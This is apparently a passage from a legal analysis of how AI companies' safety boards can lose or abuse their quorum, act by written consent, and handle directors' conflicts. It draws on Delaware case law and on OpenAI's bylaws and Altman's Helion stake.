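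Five days after Levy left, Farley signed as "the sole member of the Board" to issue 20 million shares to himself and more to people working for the company. In March he awarded himself another 5 million as the sole member of a compensation committee that the board had suspended in 2012. He also gave himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Two law firms worked on the share issues, and neither questioned his authority. One told him that the form of his minutes would be fine if the board consisted of only one person, but the board still had three seats, two of them vacant.

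Stockholders removed Farley in March 2018, and the company sued him. Laster ruled that Farley had no power to issue himself the shares or set his salary, because a board with three seats needed two directors for a meeting. Signing a written consent did not remove that requirement, because enough directors must sign to form a quorum. Otherwise, the remaining directors of a depleted board could skip meetings and leave the seats empty. A sole director can fill vacancies under section 223, but Farley had found nobody willing to serve.

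Farley also argued that the company had implicitly amended its bylaws to let him act alone. Laster ruled that a director who could not form a quorum could not amend the bylaws, even implicitly. Farley's only remaining hope was that a court would validate his acts, which courts can do for some acts that lacked proper authorization.

The timing mattered more than the number of directors. Before Levy resigned, the two men were a quorum, and the company's bylaws let the board set its own size by resolution. They could have reduced the board to one seat from the date of Levy's departure, and Farley could then have held valid meetings alone. That would have kept the company running but removed every check on him on the board.

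The same rules make resigning in protest risky. If Cole, Diaz and Ekong left Larch's board because they had lost confidence in Ames, the two remaining directors, Ames and Boyd, would be one short of a quorum. But under Delaware's default rules, those two could fill the three empty seats with people of their choice and soon have a full board again.

### Blocking a meeting by staying away

On a full board with an odd number of seats and a majority quorum, a minority cannot block a united majority by staying away. At Larch, three directors would have to be absent to prevent a quorum, and three directors could vote the motion down anyway. Boycotts work when seats are vacant, when the board is evenly split, or when some of the majority cannot attend.

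The film company Loew's had the first problem in July 1957. Its board had thirteen seats and a quorum of seven, but only nine directors in office. Five belonged to a faction led by Tomlinson, a director, and four supported the president, Vogel. The Tomlinson group called a meeting for July 30 to fill vacancies, and the other four did not come. According to Chancellor Seitz, the five acted on legal advice and elected two new directors, who immediately joined the meeting and brought attendance to seven.

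The court held that the five had no quorum to elect anyone, so the later business was also invalid, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated* recounts. An allegation that the four had conspired to keep the board from meeting did not make the election valid. In October the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Tomlinson v. Loew's* (1957), rejected an argument based on a bylaw that let the directors in office fill vacancies. The bylaw applied only if fewer directors than a quorum remained in office, and nine remained, which was enough for a quorum even though only five attended.

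The stalemate suited Vogel, who still ran the company. As president, he called a stockholders' meeting to fill the vacancies and enlarge the board to nineteen. But the stalemate also exposed his side to a lawsuit. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a stockholder to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to act, because the board could not assemble to respond. A chief executive facing a safety board has the same advantage as Vogel, since the officers stay in charge until the board makes a valid decision.

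New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, was less tolerant of a boycott in *Gearing v. Kelly* (1962). The Radium Chemical Company had four directors and a quorum of three. Kelly, his son and Margaret Lee attended a meeting in March 1961. The fourth director, Mrs. Meacham, stayed away to prevent a quorum, with the support of her mother, Mrs. Gearing. The two women's side owned half the stock. At the meeting Lee resigned, and the two Kellys then elected the elder Kelly's son-in-law to replace her.

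The trial court in *Gearing v. Kelly* declared the election void because two directors out of four were not a quorum. An appeal court reversed that ruling, and the Court of Appeals upheld the reversal five to two. State law allowed a court to order a new election "as justice may require", and the majority thought justice did not require one. Meacham and Gearing could not complain about an irregularity they had caused. A new election would also be futile, because Meacham would have to attend to show good faith, and the Kellys would win again.

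Judge Froessel, joined by Judge Dye, thought the quorum rule should have settled the case. Two directors had no power to elect a third, so there was nothing for a court to excuse. Meacham had been willing to attend meetings for the company's necessary business and refused only to attend one meant to strip her side of all control. Froessel thought the court should help neither side in a contest between two equal owners, and he objected that Gearing was not a director.

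Froessel's view gives directors more certainty, because they can tell whether a meeting is valid by counting the directors present. The majority's view prevents a director from benefiting from a boycott, but nobody can know whether the decision stands until a court has weighed each side's conduct. The majority refused to hear the objection from these two women without holding that two directors were a quorum, so a stockholder who had no part in the boycott might have had a better case.

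Delaware courts have treated staying away from a meeting as a legitimate defence in at least one later case. Alex Bäcker, the dismissed chief executive of QLess, remained a director and told the board he supported adding a new member, but then used a temporary two-to-one majority at a meeting to regain control. Potter Anderson's *Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P. v. Bäcker* (2020) explains that if Bäcker had been honest, the third director would have prevented a quorum by refusing to take part. The Court of Chancery undid the takeover, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that ruling in January 2021, according to Reynolds (2021), *Delaware high court agrees proof of director deception is enough to invalidate*. Board decisions may therefore be overturned if the majority deceived another director into completing the quorum.

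Directors can also attend a meeting and walk out before the vote. New York's nonprofit statute, as published by the State Senate, requires a quorum at the time of the vote, so a walkout can stop a decision. Delaware's section 141 refers only to a meeting "at which a quorum is present" and does not specify whether the quorum must last until the vote. A board that expects a walkout should settle this in its bylaws.

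### Nearly 600 decisions without a quorum

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that decides disputes between employers and unions, has five seats. By 2008 only two were filled, because of gridlock over confirming presidential nominees. Anticipating the shortage, the board had delegated all its powers to a group of three members. When the third left, the remaining two kept deciding cases as a quorum of that group. The NLRB's *Two-Member Cases* lists 595 decisions the two issued between January 2008 and April 2010.

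In June 2010, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board had no authority to decide cases (SCOTUSblog, *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board*, 2010). A group using the Board's delegated powers had to keep at least three members. Two of them could still decide a case if the third was disqualified from it, but not if the third seat was empty.

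The NLRB asked to reconsider 96 cases that were before the courts (Employer Law Report, *NLRB seeks remand of all 96 decisions pending in before federal courts*, 2010). The status of more than 500 others was unclear. In the first four cases, new three-member panels that included the original two members reached the same result without dissent (Cary, *NLRB Issues First Decisions in Remanded Cases*, 2010). Adding a third member didn't change those outcomes, but the parties had to wait for a second ruling. A safety board has less time to redo a decision. If it halts a release without a quorum and a court sets the decision aside, the company may release the model before the board can meet again.

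The NLRB lost its quorum again in 2025. President Trump dismissed one member in January and another's term ended in August, leaving only one member, according to Sheppard Mullin's *NLRB Regains Quorum, Trump Nominees Confirmed By Senate*. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported that two new members took office in January 2026 and faced a backlog of hundreds of cases. Whoever appoints and removes a board's members can disable it without changing its formal powers.

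*New Process Steel* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not govern Delaware companies, but it is a reason not to assume that a committee can keep acting after the board that created it loses its quorum. *Applied Energetics* did not settle whether a committee can do so, because Farley's committee had stopped operating years before he tried to use it.

### Keeping a quorum within reach

The simplest way to protect a committee's quorum is to name alternates in advance. Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code lets a board choose other directors to replace committee members who are absent or disqualified. The bylaws can also let the members who attend, even if too few for a quorum, unanimously appoint another director for that meeting. Either method would let a two-member committee like Anthropic's meet when one member is ill.

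Naming alternates can create a dispute over whether they count as serving members, the question in the title of National Law Review's *Are Alternate Committee Members “Then Serving”?* If they do, a committee of three with two alternates needs three people for a quorum instead of two. The resolution that creates the committee can avoid the dispute by setting the quorum at a specific number. Full boards have no equivalent to alternates, because Delaware directors cannot vote by proxy.

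A board can instead make sure its seats are kept filled. Section 223 provides that vacancies "may be filled", so the remaining directors can fill them but have no duty to do so. The bylaws could set a deadline of, say, 60 days. Without a fallback, such as passing the choice to an outside body, the people who benefit from the vacancy can ignore the deadline.

Attendance rules deal with directors who boycott meetings. *Board Meeting Quorum and Directors' Duty to Attend*, a guide to California law, suggests making attendance a qualification for office and letting the board declare an absentee's seat vacant. But a board without a quorum may be unable to do so, so the seat should become vacant automatically. The bylaw also has to be clear. In *Hockessin Cmty. Ctr., Inc. v. Swift*, the court held that directors had not lost their seats by missing three meetings in a row, according to Justia.

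The bylaws could also base the quorum on disinterested directors, those without a personal stake in the matter. Suppose three members of a seven-member board have a conflict over a release and one of the other four is ill. The ordinary quorum is four, so the three conflicted directors can block the meeting by staying away. If the bylaws count only the four disinterested directors, the quorum falls to three, the lowest Delaware allows for seven seats, and the meeting can go ahead. Two votes could then decide for a board of seven, so the company would also need a reliable way to determine who is conflicted.

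## Written consent: deciding without a meeting

Notice and quorum rules apply when directors meet, but a corporation can also decide by written consent, in which people sign a document instead of voting at a meeting. Under Delaware law, directors can do this only if all of them sign. Stockholders, or the members of a nonstock corporation, can usually act once a majority has signed, without warning the rest. OpenAI's first bylaws made the same people both directors and members. On a close reading, that let a majority remove a chief executive without a meeting, even if the chief executive sat on the board.

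### Directors: everyone must sign

Section 141(f) of the Delaware Code lets a board or committee act without meeting if all its members consent in writing or electronically. At Larch, either Ames or Boyd can therefore block a dismissal by written consent, and a member who supports the dismissal but can't be reached can delay it.

Directors can act by written consent only if all of them sign and there are enough of them for a quorum. George Farley, the sole remaining director of Applied Energetics, therefore could not run the company by signing consents on his own. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, Vice Chancellor Laster explained that consent must be unanimous because directors can skip the discussion only when they already agree.

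Laster drew on a 1964 review of Delaware's corporation law by Ernest Folk, who had considered whether a majority of directors should be able to act by written consent. Folk saw two problems. A signature proves that a director knew about the decision, but nobody could be sure that the directors who had not signed knew about it. Majority consent would also undermine meetings, where directors exchange ideas and might reach agreement.

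A company's certificate or bylaws can restrict directors' use of written consent, but section 141(f) does not allow them to relax the unanimity rule. A nonstock corporation may have more flexibility, since section 141(j) allows its certificate to arrange the management of its affairs differently. A charity that wanted five of six signatures to be enough could try writing that into its certificate, but a bylaw would not be sufficient.

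Written consent suits decisions that no director opposes, because every director must sign. OpenAI's nonprofit board used it on September 15, 2024 to give the Safety and Security Committee its powers, including the power to halt OpenAI's releases, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025). Altman, the chief executive, had rejoined the board by then, so the board needed his signature to grant those powers this way.

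Written consent can also help a very small committee. A committee of two, like Anthropic's in October 2026, normally needs both members at a meeting, so requiring both signatures makes a decision no harder and saves them from finding a time to meet. On a committee of five, however, the default rules would let two members halt a release at a meeting attended by three, while a written decision would need all five to agree.

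### Members and stockholders: a majority is enough

Section 228 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders or members act "without prior notice" if enough of them sign a consent. The signers must hold at least as many votes as the decision would need at a meeting where everyone attended and voted. The corporation must receive enough signed consents within 60 days of receiving the first, and must then promptly notify those who did not sign. A company can remove this power only in its certificate of incorporation, not in its bylaws.

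Stockholders of Applied Energetics used this power against Farley. In September 2017 a group of them offered the company financing if he resigned. He refused any deal in which he lost his board seat and salary. The group then collected signatures from holders of 58% of the stock and delivered them on March 8, 2018. That removed Farley and filled all three board seats without a stockholders' meeting.

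The group had to ask other stockholders for their signatures, so its plan was not secret. Surprise is realistic only when a few people hold most of the votes, as in a charity with a handful of members or a company where one trust owns a whole class of stock.

The reason for treating directors more strictly goes back to the 1915 *Lippman* decision. Directors owe one another their judgment and experience, so they cannot send a proxy to vote for them. Stockholders and members can, and the law does not expect them to confer before they vote. This reasoning is weaker for a charity whose members are its directors, because the same few people must deliberate when they act as directors but not when they act as members.

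### OpenAI's 2016 bylaws

OpenAI's nonprofit adopted its first bylaws partly by written consent, effective January 4, 2016. Under Article II of the version OpenAI filed with California's attorney general in 2017, the directors are the nonprofit's members. A person becomes a member when elected to the board and stops being one when they leave it.

Under Article III, only the members can elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. Article VI lets the board dismiss officers, including the chief executive, with or without cause.

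| Decision | Who decides | At a meeting | By written consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a director | Members | A majority of all members | A majority of all members |
| Dismiss the chief executive from office | Board | A majority of the directors present | Every director |

Article IV of the bylaws requires every director's consent for the board to decide something in writing, while Article II lets the members do so by majority. The two rules are easy to confuse because the same people sign in both cases. On a board of six, four people can remove a director by written consent, because that is a decision of the members, but dismissing the chief executive this way is a decision of the board and requires all six signatures.

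Under these bylaws, a chief executive with a board seat would have at least two days' notice of a board meeting and would chair it. The president or any two directors can call a special meeting, and every director must receive notice of the date, place and time, either four days ahead by first-class mail or 48 hours ahead by telephone, email or in person. The annual meeting requires the same notice. Under Article VI, the president is the chief executive and presides at all board meetings.

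### The two-step route

Suppose four directors on a six-member board want to dismiss the chief executive, who holds one of the other two seats. OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

First, the four sign a consent as members to remove the other two from the board. This requires a majority of the six members, so at least four must sign. When the corporation receives the consent, the two cease to be directors and, under Article II, members.

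The same four then sign a second consent, this time as directors. They are now the entire board, so their consent is unanimous, and they exceed the quorum of three required when four directors are in office. This consent dismisses the chief executive and can appoint a successor.

Neither step requires a meeting or advance notice, but the board consent must take effect second. Otherwise it would fail, because two sitting directors had not signed it. The four can still sign both documents on the same afternoon. Section 141(f) allows a consent to take effect on a stated event within 60 days, so the board consent could take effect when the corporation receives the first document. Until then, any of the four could withdraw their consent.

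The bylaws let members deliver a consent to the corporation's registered office in Delaware, its principal place of business or its secretary. They allow electronic delivery to the last two only if the board has already approved it by resolution. Asking the board for that resolution would defeat the purpose, so it would be safer to sign on paper and have someone carry the document to the registered office.

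The alternatives for a board of six compare as follows.

| Method | Advance notice | Support needed | Is the chief executive still a director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting, all six attend | 48 hours | 4 votes | Yes |
| Board meeting, four attend | 48 hours | 3 votes | Yes |
| Board consent alone | None | 6 signatures | Yes |
| Members' consent, then board consent | None | The same 4 signatures twice | No |

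The two-step route takes as many people as winning a vote at a fully attended meeting. If only the quorum of four attended, three votes could dismiss the chief executive, so a group of three might do better to give notice of a meeting and hope for absences. The two-step route lets a group of four act immediately and in private.

This route is also harsher than a meeting, because it removes every director who would refuse to sign, even one who simply disagrees with the other four. The four could re-elect that director afterwards. Or they could use the members' consent to remove only the chief executive from the board, then call a meeting of the remaining five. The fifth director could then raise objections at the meeting, but the chief executive would learn of the removal before the meeting took place, because the corporation must promptly notify members who did not sign.

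### Two grounds for a challenge

A removed director could begin by arguing that the first consent had no effect because no members existed to sign it. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in December 2015 provides that the corporation "shall not have any members", and the certificate overrides the bylaws.

The four OpenAI directors would probably win a dispute over whether the corporation had members. Section 102 of the Delaware Code provides that nonstock corporations "shall have members", and the Code overrides the certificate. If neither the certificate nor the bylaws define the members, the Code treats the people entitled to elect the governing body as the members, and at OpenAI those people were the directors. A board meeting with proper notice would have avoided the dispute, because the board's power to dismiss an officer does not depend on whether the corporation has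 members.

The other objection is that the route evades the rules on meetings. In *Applied Energetics*, Laster wrote that written consent is for directors who already agree and could validly decide at a meeting, and is not a way to avoid holding one. The director in that case lacked a quorum, whereas the four would have one. Even so, a removed director could cite the remark against colleagues who became unanimous only by removing everyone who disagreed.

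The four could reply that the Code expressly allows members to act without notice and that the bylaws allow them to remove directors without cause. They also would not have misled anyone with a false agenda, as the majority at Altumind did. But under *Schnell* a court can still undo a lawful step it finds inequitable, so their reasons for avoiding a meeting would matter. The court should give more weight to evidence that the chief executive would use two days' notice to destroy records than to a wish to avoid an awkward argument.

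### Which bylaws applied in 2023

OpenAI had probably amended these bylaws by November 2023. The 2016 text limits the board to seven directors, but the nonprofit had nine at the start of 2023, before Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left. Unless OpenAI ignored the limit, the members had raised it, and they could have changed the rules on written consent at the same time.

A copy of the amended bylaws is hard to find. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an article on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, reports that before October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. The article is based on papers from an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its report is consistent with the 2016 rule for meetings, but it doesn't show whether a majority of members could still remove directors by signing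 a document. The two-step route is therefore an interpretation of the 2016 text and may not describe what the directors did in 2023.

### What a board gains and loses

The main advantage of written consent is that a decision can take effect before the chief executive learns of it. Two days is long enough for a popular chief executive to rally employees and investors, as Market Basket's directors feared. The secrecy does not last, because the other members must be notified promptly and staff will notice a change of chief executive. The board has to be ready for the reaction on the same day, without having tested how strong it will be.

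The main drawback of written consent is the loss of discussion. An organizer can approach the other directors one at a time, so the fourth may see three signatures and never hear that the second signer hesitated. The four can avoid this by talking together before they sign, and *Klaassen* allows a majority to prepare a dismissal in private. But they still would not hear from the two directors they are about to remove. If the case against the chief executive rests on documents that one colleague supplied, those two may be the only directors with a reason to question the documents.

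A signed consent is good evidence of who agreed, to what wording and on what date, and the Code requires the corporation to file a board's consents with its minutes. But the consent does not have to show what the directors had read, which alternatives they considered or why they acted. Employees and regulators will ask a safety board for its reasons almost immediately, so the directors should write them down before signing.

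A meeting does not guarantee a better record than written consent. At Applied Energetics, the minutes of the July 2012 meeting that apparently cut the board from six seats to three were never signed. A signed consent would have settled how many seats the board had, but eight years later Laster noted that the parties could still arguably dispute the number.

The greatest danger of written consent for a safety board is that any majority can use it. If the board splits into factions, each has a reason to act before the other does. A chief executive with three allies on a board of six could remove the two most safety-minded directors overnight, before they had a chance to object. The smaller the board, the fewer allies this takes. OpenAI's 2017 registration form listed Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its three directors. Under the bylaws filed with the form, any two of them could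 have removed the third by signing a document.

A charity can use its certificate to prevent members from removing directors by written consent without warning. The certificate could allow removal only at a meeting, or make a consent effective only after every member has had a few days' notice. Either rule would protect a chief executive as much as a safety-minded minority. The charity could also give the members' powers to people who are not directors, so that directors cannot remove one another. These outside members could still act quickly and without warning, and the charity would have to decide who chooses them.

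## Recusal: when directors with a personal stake must step aside

Recusal rules keep directors who stand to gain or lose personally from a decision out of some or all of the deliberation and voting, whereas the rules on notice, quorum and written consent treat all directors alike. On a board of five or six, losing one or two voters can change the result, so directors in a dispute have a reason to fight over who must step aside.

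### Disclosing, leaving and not voting

A director with a conflict can disclose it to colleagues, leave the room during the discussion, and abstain from voting. People use "recusal" for any combination of these. At Larch, Ames may argue against being dismissed but must leave before the vote.

Disclosure has to come before recusal, because directors cannot ask a colleague to step aside over an interest they know nothing about. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI's directors had asked him to step down in 2023 because they knew little about his personal investments and could not tell how he might benefit from the company's deals.

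When a director leaves the discussion, the others can speak freely, but they lose access to what that director knows. Altman held a significant stake in Reddit while he helped negotiate a $200 million data deal between Reddit and OpenAI. He defended his role in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to GeekWire, he testified that the deal came out of a mediation, with legal action threatened, and that he took part at the board's request because he knew the background best.

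A director who sits out the vote may still influence how the others vote. A chief executive who proposes a deal, presents the case for it and answers the board's questions has already done a lot to get it approved.

### What section 144 protects

Section 144 of the Delaware Code, the state's main conflict-of-interest rule, sets out how a company can make a deal with one of its own directors or officers without a court later undoing the deal because of the conflict. It does not require anyone to step aside.

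The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) rewrote the section in March 2025. Under the old text, a conflict alone did not make a contract void or voidable if disinterested directors or the stockholders had approved it, or if it was fair. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) points out that the old section did not address directors' fiduciary duties, which judges had developed in their decisions. The new text gives much stronger protection. If a transaction meets any one of three conditions, it "may not be the subject of equitable relief" because of the conflict, and the directors and officers do not owe damages for it.

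| Condition | What it requires | Available to a charity? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by disinterested directors | Everyone on the board or committee knows the material facts. A majority of its disinterested directors approve, in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is interested, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. | Yes |
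| Approval by disinterested stockholders | An informed, uncoerced majority of the votes they cast | No |
| Fairness | The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders. | Yes |

The last column follows from section 114 of the Delaware Code, which applies section 144 to nonprofit corporations but leaves out the stockholder vote.

Deals with a controlling stockholder have separate but similar conditions. Controlling stockholders include anyone whose stock carries the right to elect directors who hold a majority of the board's votes. Anthropic's trust appears to qualify, although it has no financial stake in the company.

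Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that many people saw the 2025 law as an attempt to win back companies thinking of leaving Delaware. A Clearway Energy stockholder soon challenged the law. In April 2024, Clearway had completed an asset purchase involving its majority stockholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025) records that a committee of directors whom the board considered independent had approved the deal, and the stockholders had not voted on it.

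The lawsuit, *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, raised two constitutional questions: whether the legislature had unlawfully taken power away from the Court of Chancery, and whether it could apply the new rules to past deals. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on both points, unanimously according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear these claims and that the legislature had only set the standards for granting relief, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. They also found that nobody had lost a vested right. The new rules therefore cover earlier deals, except in lawsuits that were pending on February 17, 2025.

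Under Section 144, people can still sue because a company broke Delaware's procedures or its own certificate or bylaws, so a safety board that handles a conflict correctly can still lose in court because it failed to give notice. Courts can also still review measures meant to prevent a change in the board's membership.

### Can chief executives vote on their own dismissal?

Section 144 covers an "act or transaction" between a company and its directors or officers. A severance agreement clearly qualifies. A dismissal is harder to classify, because the company ends the relationship without the officer's agreement. The legislature added the word "act" in 2025, and a lawyer could argue that it covers a dismissal. Even then, section 144 would not stop the chief executive from voting, because it only describes when a conflicted decision is protected from certain claims.

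Sections 141 and 142 of the Delaware Code, on directors and officers, do not prevent such a vote either, so any bar must come from the company's certificate, bylaws or conflict policy.

If the bylaws don't bar directors with a personal stake from voting, the remaining check is the director's duty of loyalty, which a court can enforce even when a vote complied with every written rule. But the case would be awkward to bring. If the chief executive's vote defeats the motion, the board has made no decision for a court to set aside. The other directors would have to persuade a judge to treat a failed motion as if it had passed. Writing the bar into the bylaws beforehand would be much easier.

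Few people can judge their own performance fairly, which is a reason to keep chief executives from voting on their own dismissal. The members or stockholders did choose the chief executive as a director, and a chief executive may honestly believe that the dismissal would harm the organization, but they can make that case to the board without a vote.

### OpenAI's 2016 bylaws and California's stricter rules

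Article VII of OpenAI's 2016 bylaws closely follows the old section 144. It applies to contracts and transactions between the nonprofit and its directors, its officers, or any organization they help run or have a financial interest in. A conflict alone does not undo such a deal if the board knows the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approve in good faith, or if the deal is fair. Interested directors may count towards the quorum.

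Suppose four of six directors have invested in an energy company, and OpenAI wants to buy power from it. The quorum is four, and all six attend. Article VII accepts the approval of the two disinterested directors "even though the disinterested directors be less than a quorum". Both must agree, since a majority of two is two.

Article IV normally requires a majority of the directors present, so if the four investors stay in the room and abstain, the other two directors' votes are not enough. But according to Morris James (2018), the Delaware court held in *Cummings v. Eden* (2018) that section 141 does not make a deal void when only one disinterested director has voted for it, although the directors may then have to prove that the deal was entirely fair. It is safer to give the decision to a committee of the two disinterested directors, because only their votes then count. Section 144 now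 requires such a committee if most of the board is interested and the directors want to rely on approval by disinterested directors.

Article VII does not cover dismissals. Article VI lets the board remove any officer and does not exclude that officer's own vote. Under these articles, a chief executive on the board could vote against being dismissed, then be an interested director when the board considered severance pay. Article VII also requires directors to follow any conflict policy the nonprofit has, so a policy could have barred officers from voting on their own dismissal.

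The bylaws were stricter about the audit committee, which OpenAI needed in any year when it had to register in California and had gross revenue of at least $2 million. Staff could not sit on it, nor could anyone with a material financial interest in a business that dealt with OpenAI. These exclusions did not depend on someone noticing a conflict during a meeting.

California applies a similar idea to the whole board of a charity incorporated there. Under section 5227 of its Corporations Code, no more than 49% of the directors may be people the charity has paid in the past year for work other than serving as a director, or close relatives of those people. A board of six could include two paid executives but not three. Three of the six directors on OpenAI's board in November 2023 were executives, so the board would have exceeded the limit if the nonprofit itself paid all three.

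Section 5233 covers deals in which a director has a material financial interest. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, it must be fair and for the charity's own benefit, and the board must find that the charity could not reasonably have got better terms. A majority of the directors in office must also approve it in advance, without counting the interested directors' votes. A board of six therefore needs four votes. If two directors are interested, the other four must all vote for the deal. If three are interested, the board cannot approve it this way, whereas under Article VII two of the other three directors could have approved it.

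### How a court judged a charity's interested directors

The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a Delaware charity, had four directors in 1985: Fred Kirby, his brother Allan and their sisters Grace and Ann. About 80% of its assets were shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. Tax law required the foundation to sell most of those shares by 1986 or pay an extra tax. It swapped them at market prices for American Express shares that Alleghany owned.

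Fred and Allan, who were also directors of Alleghany, stayed out of the meeting at which its board approved the swap. But they and their sisters voted for it as directors of the foundation, and all four owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of charities, challenged the deal and asked for independent directors.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument that the brothers' absence from Alleghany's meeting had removed the conflict. Their absence protected Alleghany's side of the deal but not the foundation's. Grace and Ann held no position at Alleghany, but their shares were enough to make them interested too.

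The attorney general wanted the court to apply the law of trusts, which almost completely bans trustees from dealing with themselves. Walsh applied corporate law instead, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation. A charity could therefore make a deal with its directors if independent directors approved it or if it was fair. No independent committee was possible here, so the court had to decide whether both the price and the bargaining were fair. It found the swap fair because other buyers would probably have demanded a discount and the foundation's lawyer had bargained with Alleghany's bank for over a month.

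Despite this result, Walsh wrote that a court should examine a charity's deal more closely than a business's, even when independent directors have approved it. Courts can also remove a disloyal charity director, particularly if the people who elect that director are too close to the director to do it. In 1991 section 144 did not directly apply to charities. Now that it does, it is unclear how much of the closer review still applies after the 2025 amendment.

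### Altman and Helion

Helion is developing nuclear fusion, a possible source of power for OpenAI's data centers. Altman has backed the company since 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. He confirmed in his testimony that he owned about a third of it, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. He also chaired its board until March 2026. Lamba (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* that he stepped down as the two companies began to discuss working together. He kept his financial interest and promised to recuse himself from any negotiations.

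Altman is no longer a director of both companies, but like the Kirby sisters he still owns stock in the other party to a possible deal, so the scope of his recusal at OpenAI matters. He testified that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". On that description, he could still have suggested a deal or shaped OpenAI's energy plans. He acknowledged that securing energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time.

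The House committee's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If the report is right, he took part at the stage that determines which deals the board considers. Section 144 now lets a company rely on approval by disinterested directors only if they know about the interested person's part in initiating and negotiating the deal.

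Altman replies that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. He also testified that OpenAI had never bought power from the company, although a 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so. A Helion spokesperson also said Altman had recused himself from a potential deal.

OpenAI's board strengthened its conflict policy in 2024, after Altman's return, and set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts. *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (Jin and Clark, 2026) reported that the board never disclosed the policy's details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the policy covers proposing a deal or stops a chief executive from voting on their own dismissal. In May 2026 the House committee asked OpenAI for every conflict policy it had adopted since 2015.

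### How recusal changes the count

The effect of a recusal depends on how the rules define a majority. If two directors on a board of six step aside, a motion that needs a majority of all directors passes only if the remaining four all vote for it. If the motion needs a majority of those voting, three votes are enough.

With n directors and r recusals, a majority of all directors is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, however many step aside. A majority of those voting is ⌊(n − r)/2⌋ + 1, which falls as r rises. For a board of six, assuming that everyone else votes:

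| Directors who step aside | Voters left | Votes needed: majority of all directors | Votes needed: majority of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Out of reach | 2 |

Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, so the number of votes needed can depend on whether conflicted directors leave the room. If the two conflicted directors stay without voting, six directors are present and the motion needs four votes. If they leave, four are present and it needs three.

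Whether a chief executive abstains or leaves the meeting can decide whether they keep the job. Suppose a motion needs a majority of the directors present. On a board of six, three directors favour dismissal, and the chief executive and two others oppose it. If the chief executive stays and abstains, the motion needs four votes and fails with three. If the chief executive leaves, five directors are present and three votes are enough. A policy that only tells conflicted directors to abstain would therefore have the same effect here as letting the chief executive vote against dismissal.

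A board can lose its quorum when recused directors leave the meeting. If two directors leave a board of six, the remaining four are exactly a quorum, so one illness could stop the meeting. Section 144 lets interested directors count towards the quorum for a transaction, but a director who has left the room may no longer count as present. To avoid losing the quorum, the bylaws can provide that recused directors count towards it but are excluded when calculating how many votes a motion needs.

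### Too little recusal and too much

Too little recusal lets insiders decide matters in which they have a stake. George Farley, who awarded himself shares and a salary at Applied Energetics, is an extreme case. A harder case for an AI company is the release of a profitable but possibly dangerous model. Section 144 does not treat a benefit that all stockholders share as a conflict. A director whose shares would rise sharply after the release could therefore count as disinterested, even though the prospect of that gain is the kind of commercial pressure a safety board is meant to resist. The answer may differ for a nonprofit's board. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit who owned shares in the PBC would have a stake in a different company, much as the Kirbys did. A safety board worried about this needs a stricter definition of a conflict, or a rule against owning the shares.

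Too much recusal can exclude the directors most likely to object. In the earlier example of a six-member board, three directors favour dismissal and the chief executive has left the room. An ally of the chief executive now claims that one of the three also has a conflict, and that director leaves too. The motion needs three votes from the four remaining directors, but only two support it. Safety specialists are especially vulnerable to such claims because many have worked for, advised or taken funding from other AI organizations.

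If enough directors step aside, too few remain to make a decision. At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. If sitting on both boards disqualified a director from decisions about dealings between the two organizations, only two directors could take part.

Courts have long handled this problem with the rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a conflict hear a case if every other available judge would have one too. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a stake. Delaware company law similarly lets interested directors approve a deal, but they must then prove to a court that it was fair, as in *Oberly*. That works tolerably well for a share swap, because a judge can compare the price with the market,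 but it would work badly for a decision to release a model or keep a chief executive, which has no market price.

A safety board can avoid relying on the rule of necessity by arranging for substitutes. On a committee, alternates can replace disqualified members. For a full board, the bylaws could allow back only as many conflicted directors as are needed for a quorum, starting with those who have the least at stake, and require them to explain their interests in the minutes.

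### Who decides that a conflict exists

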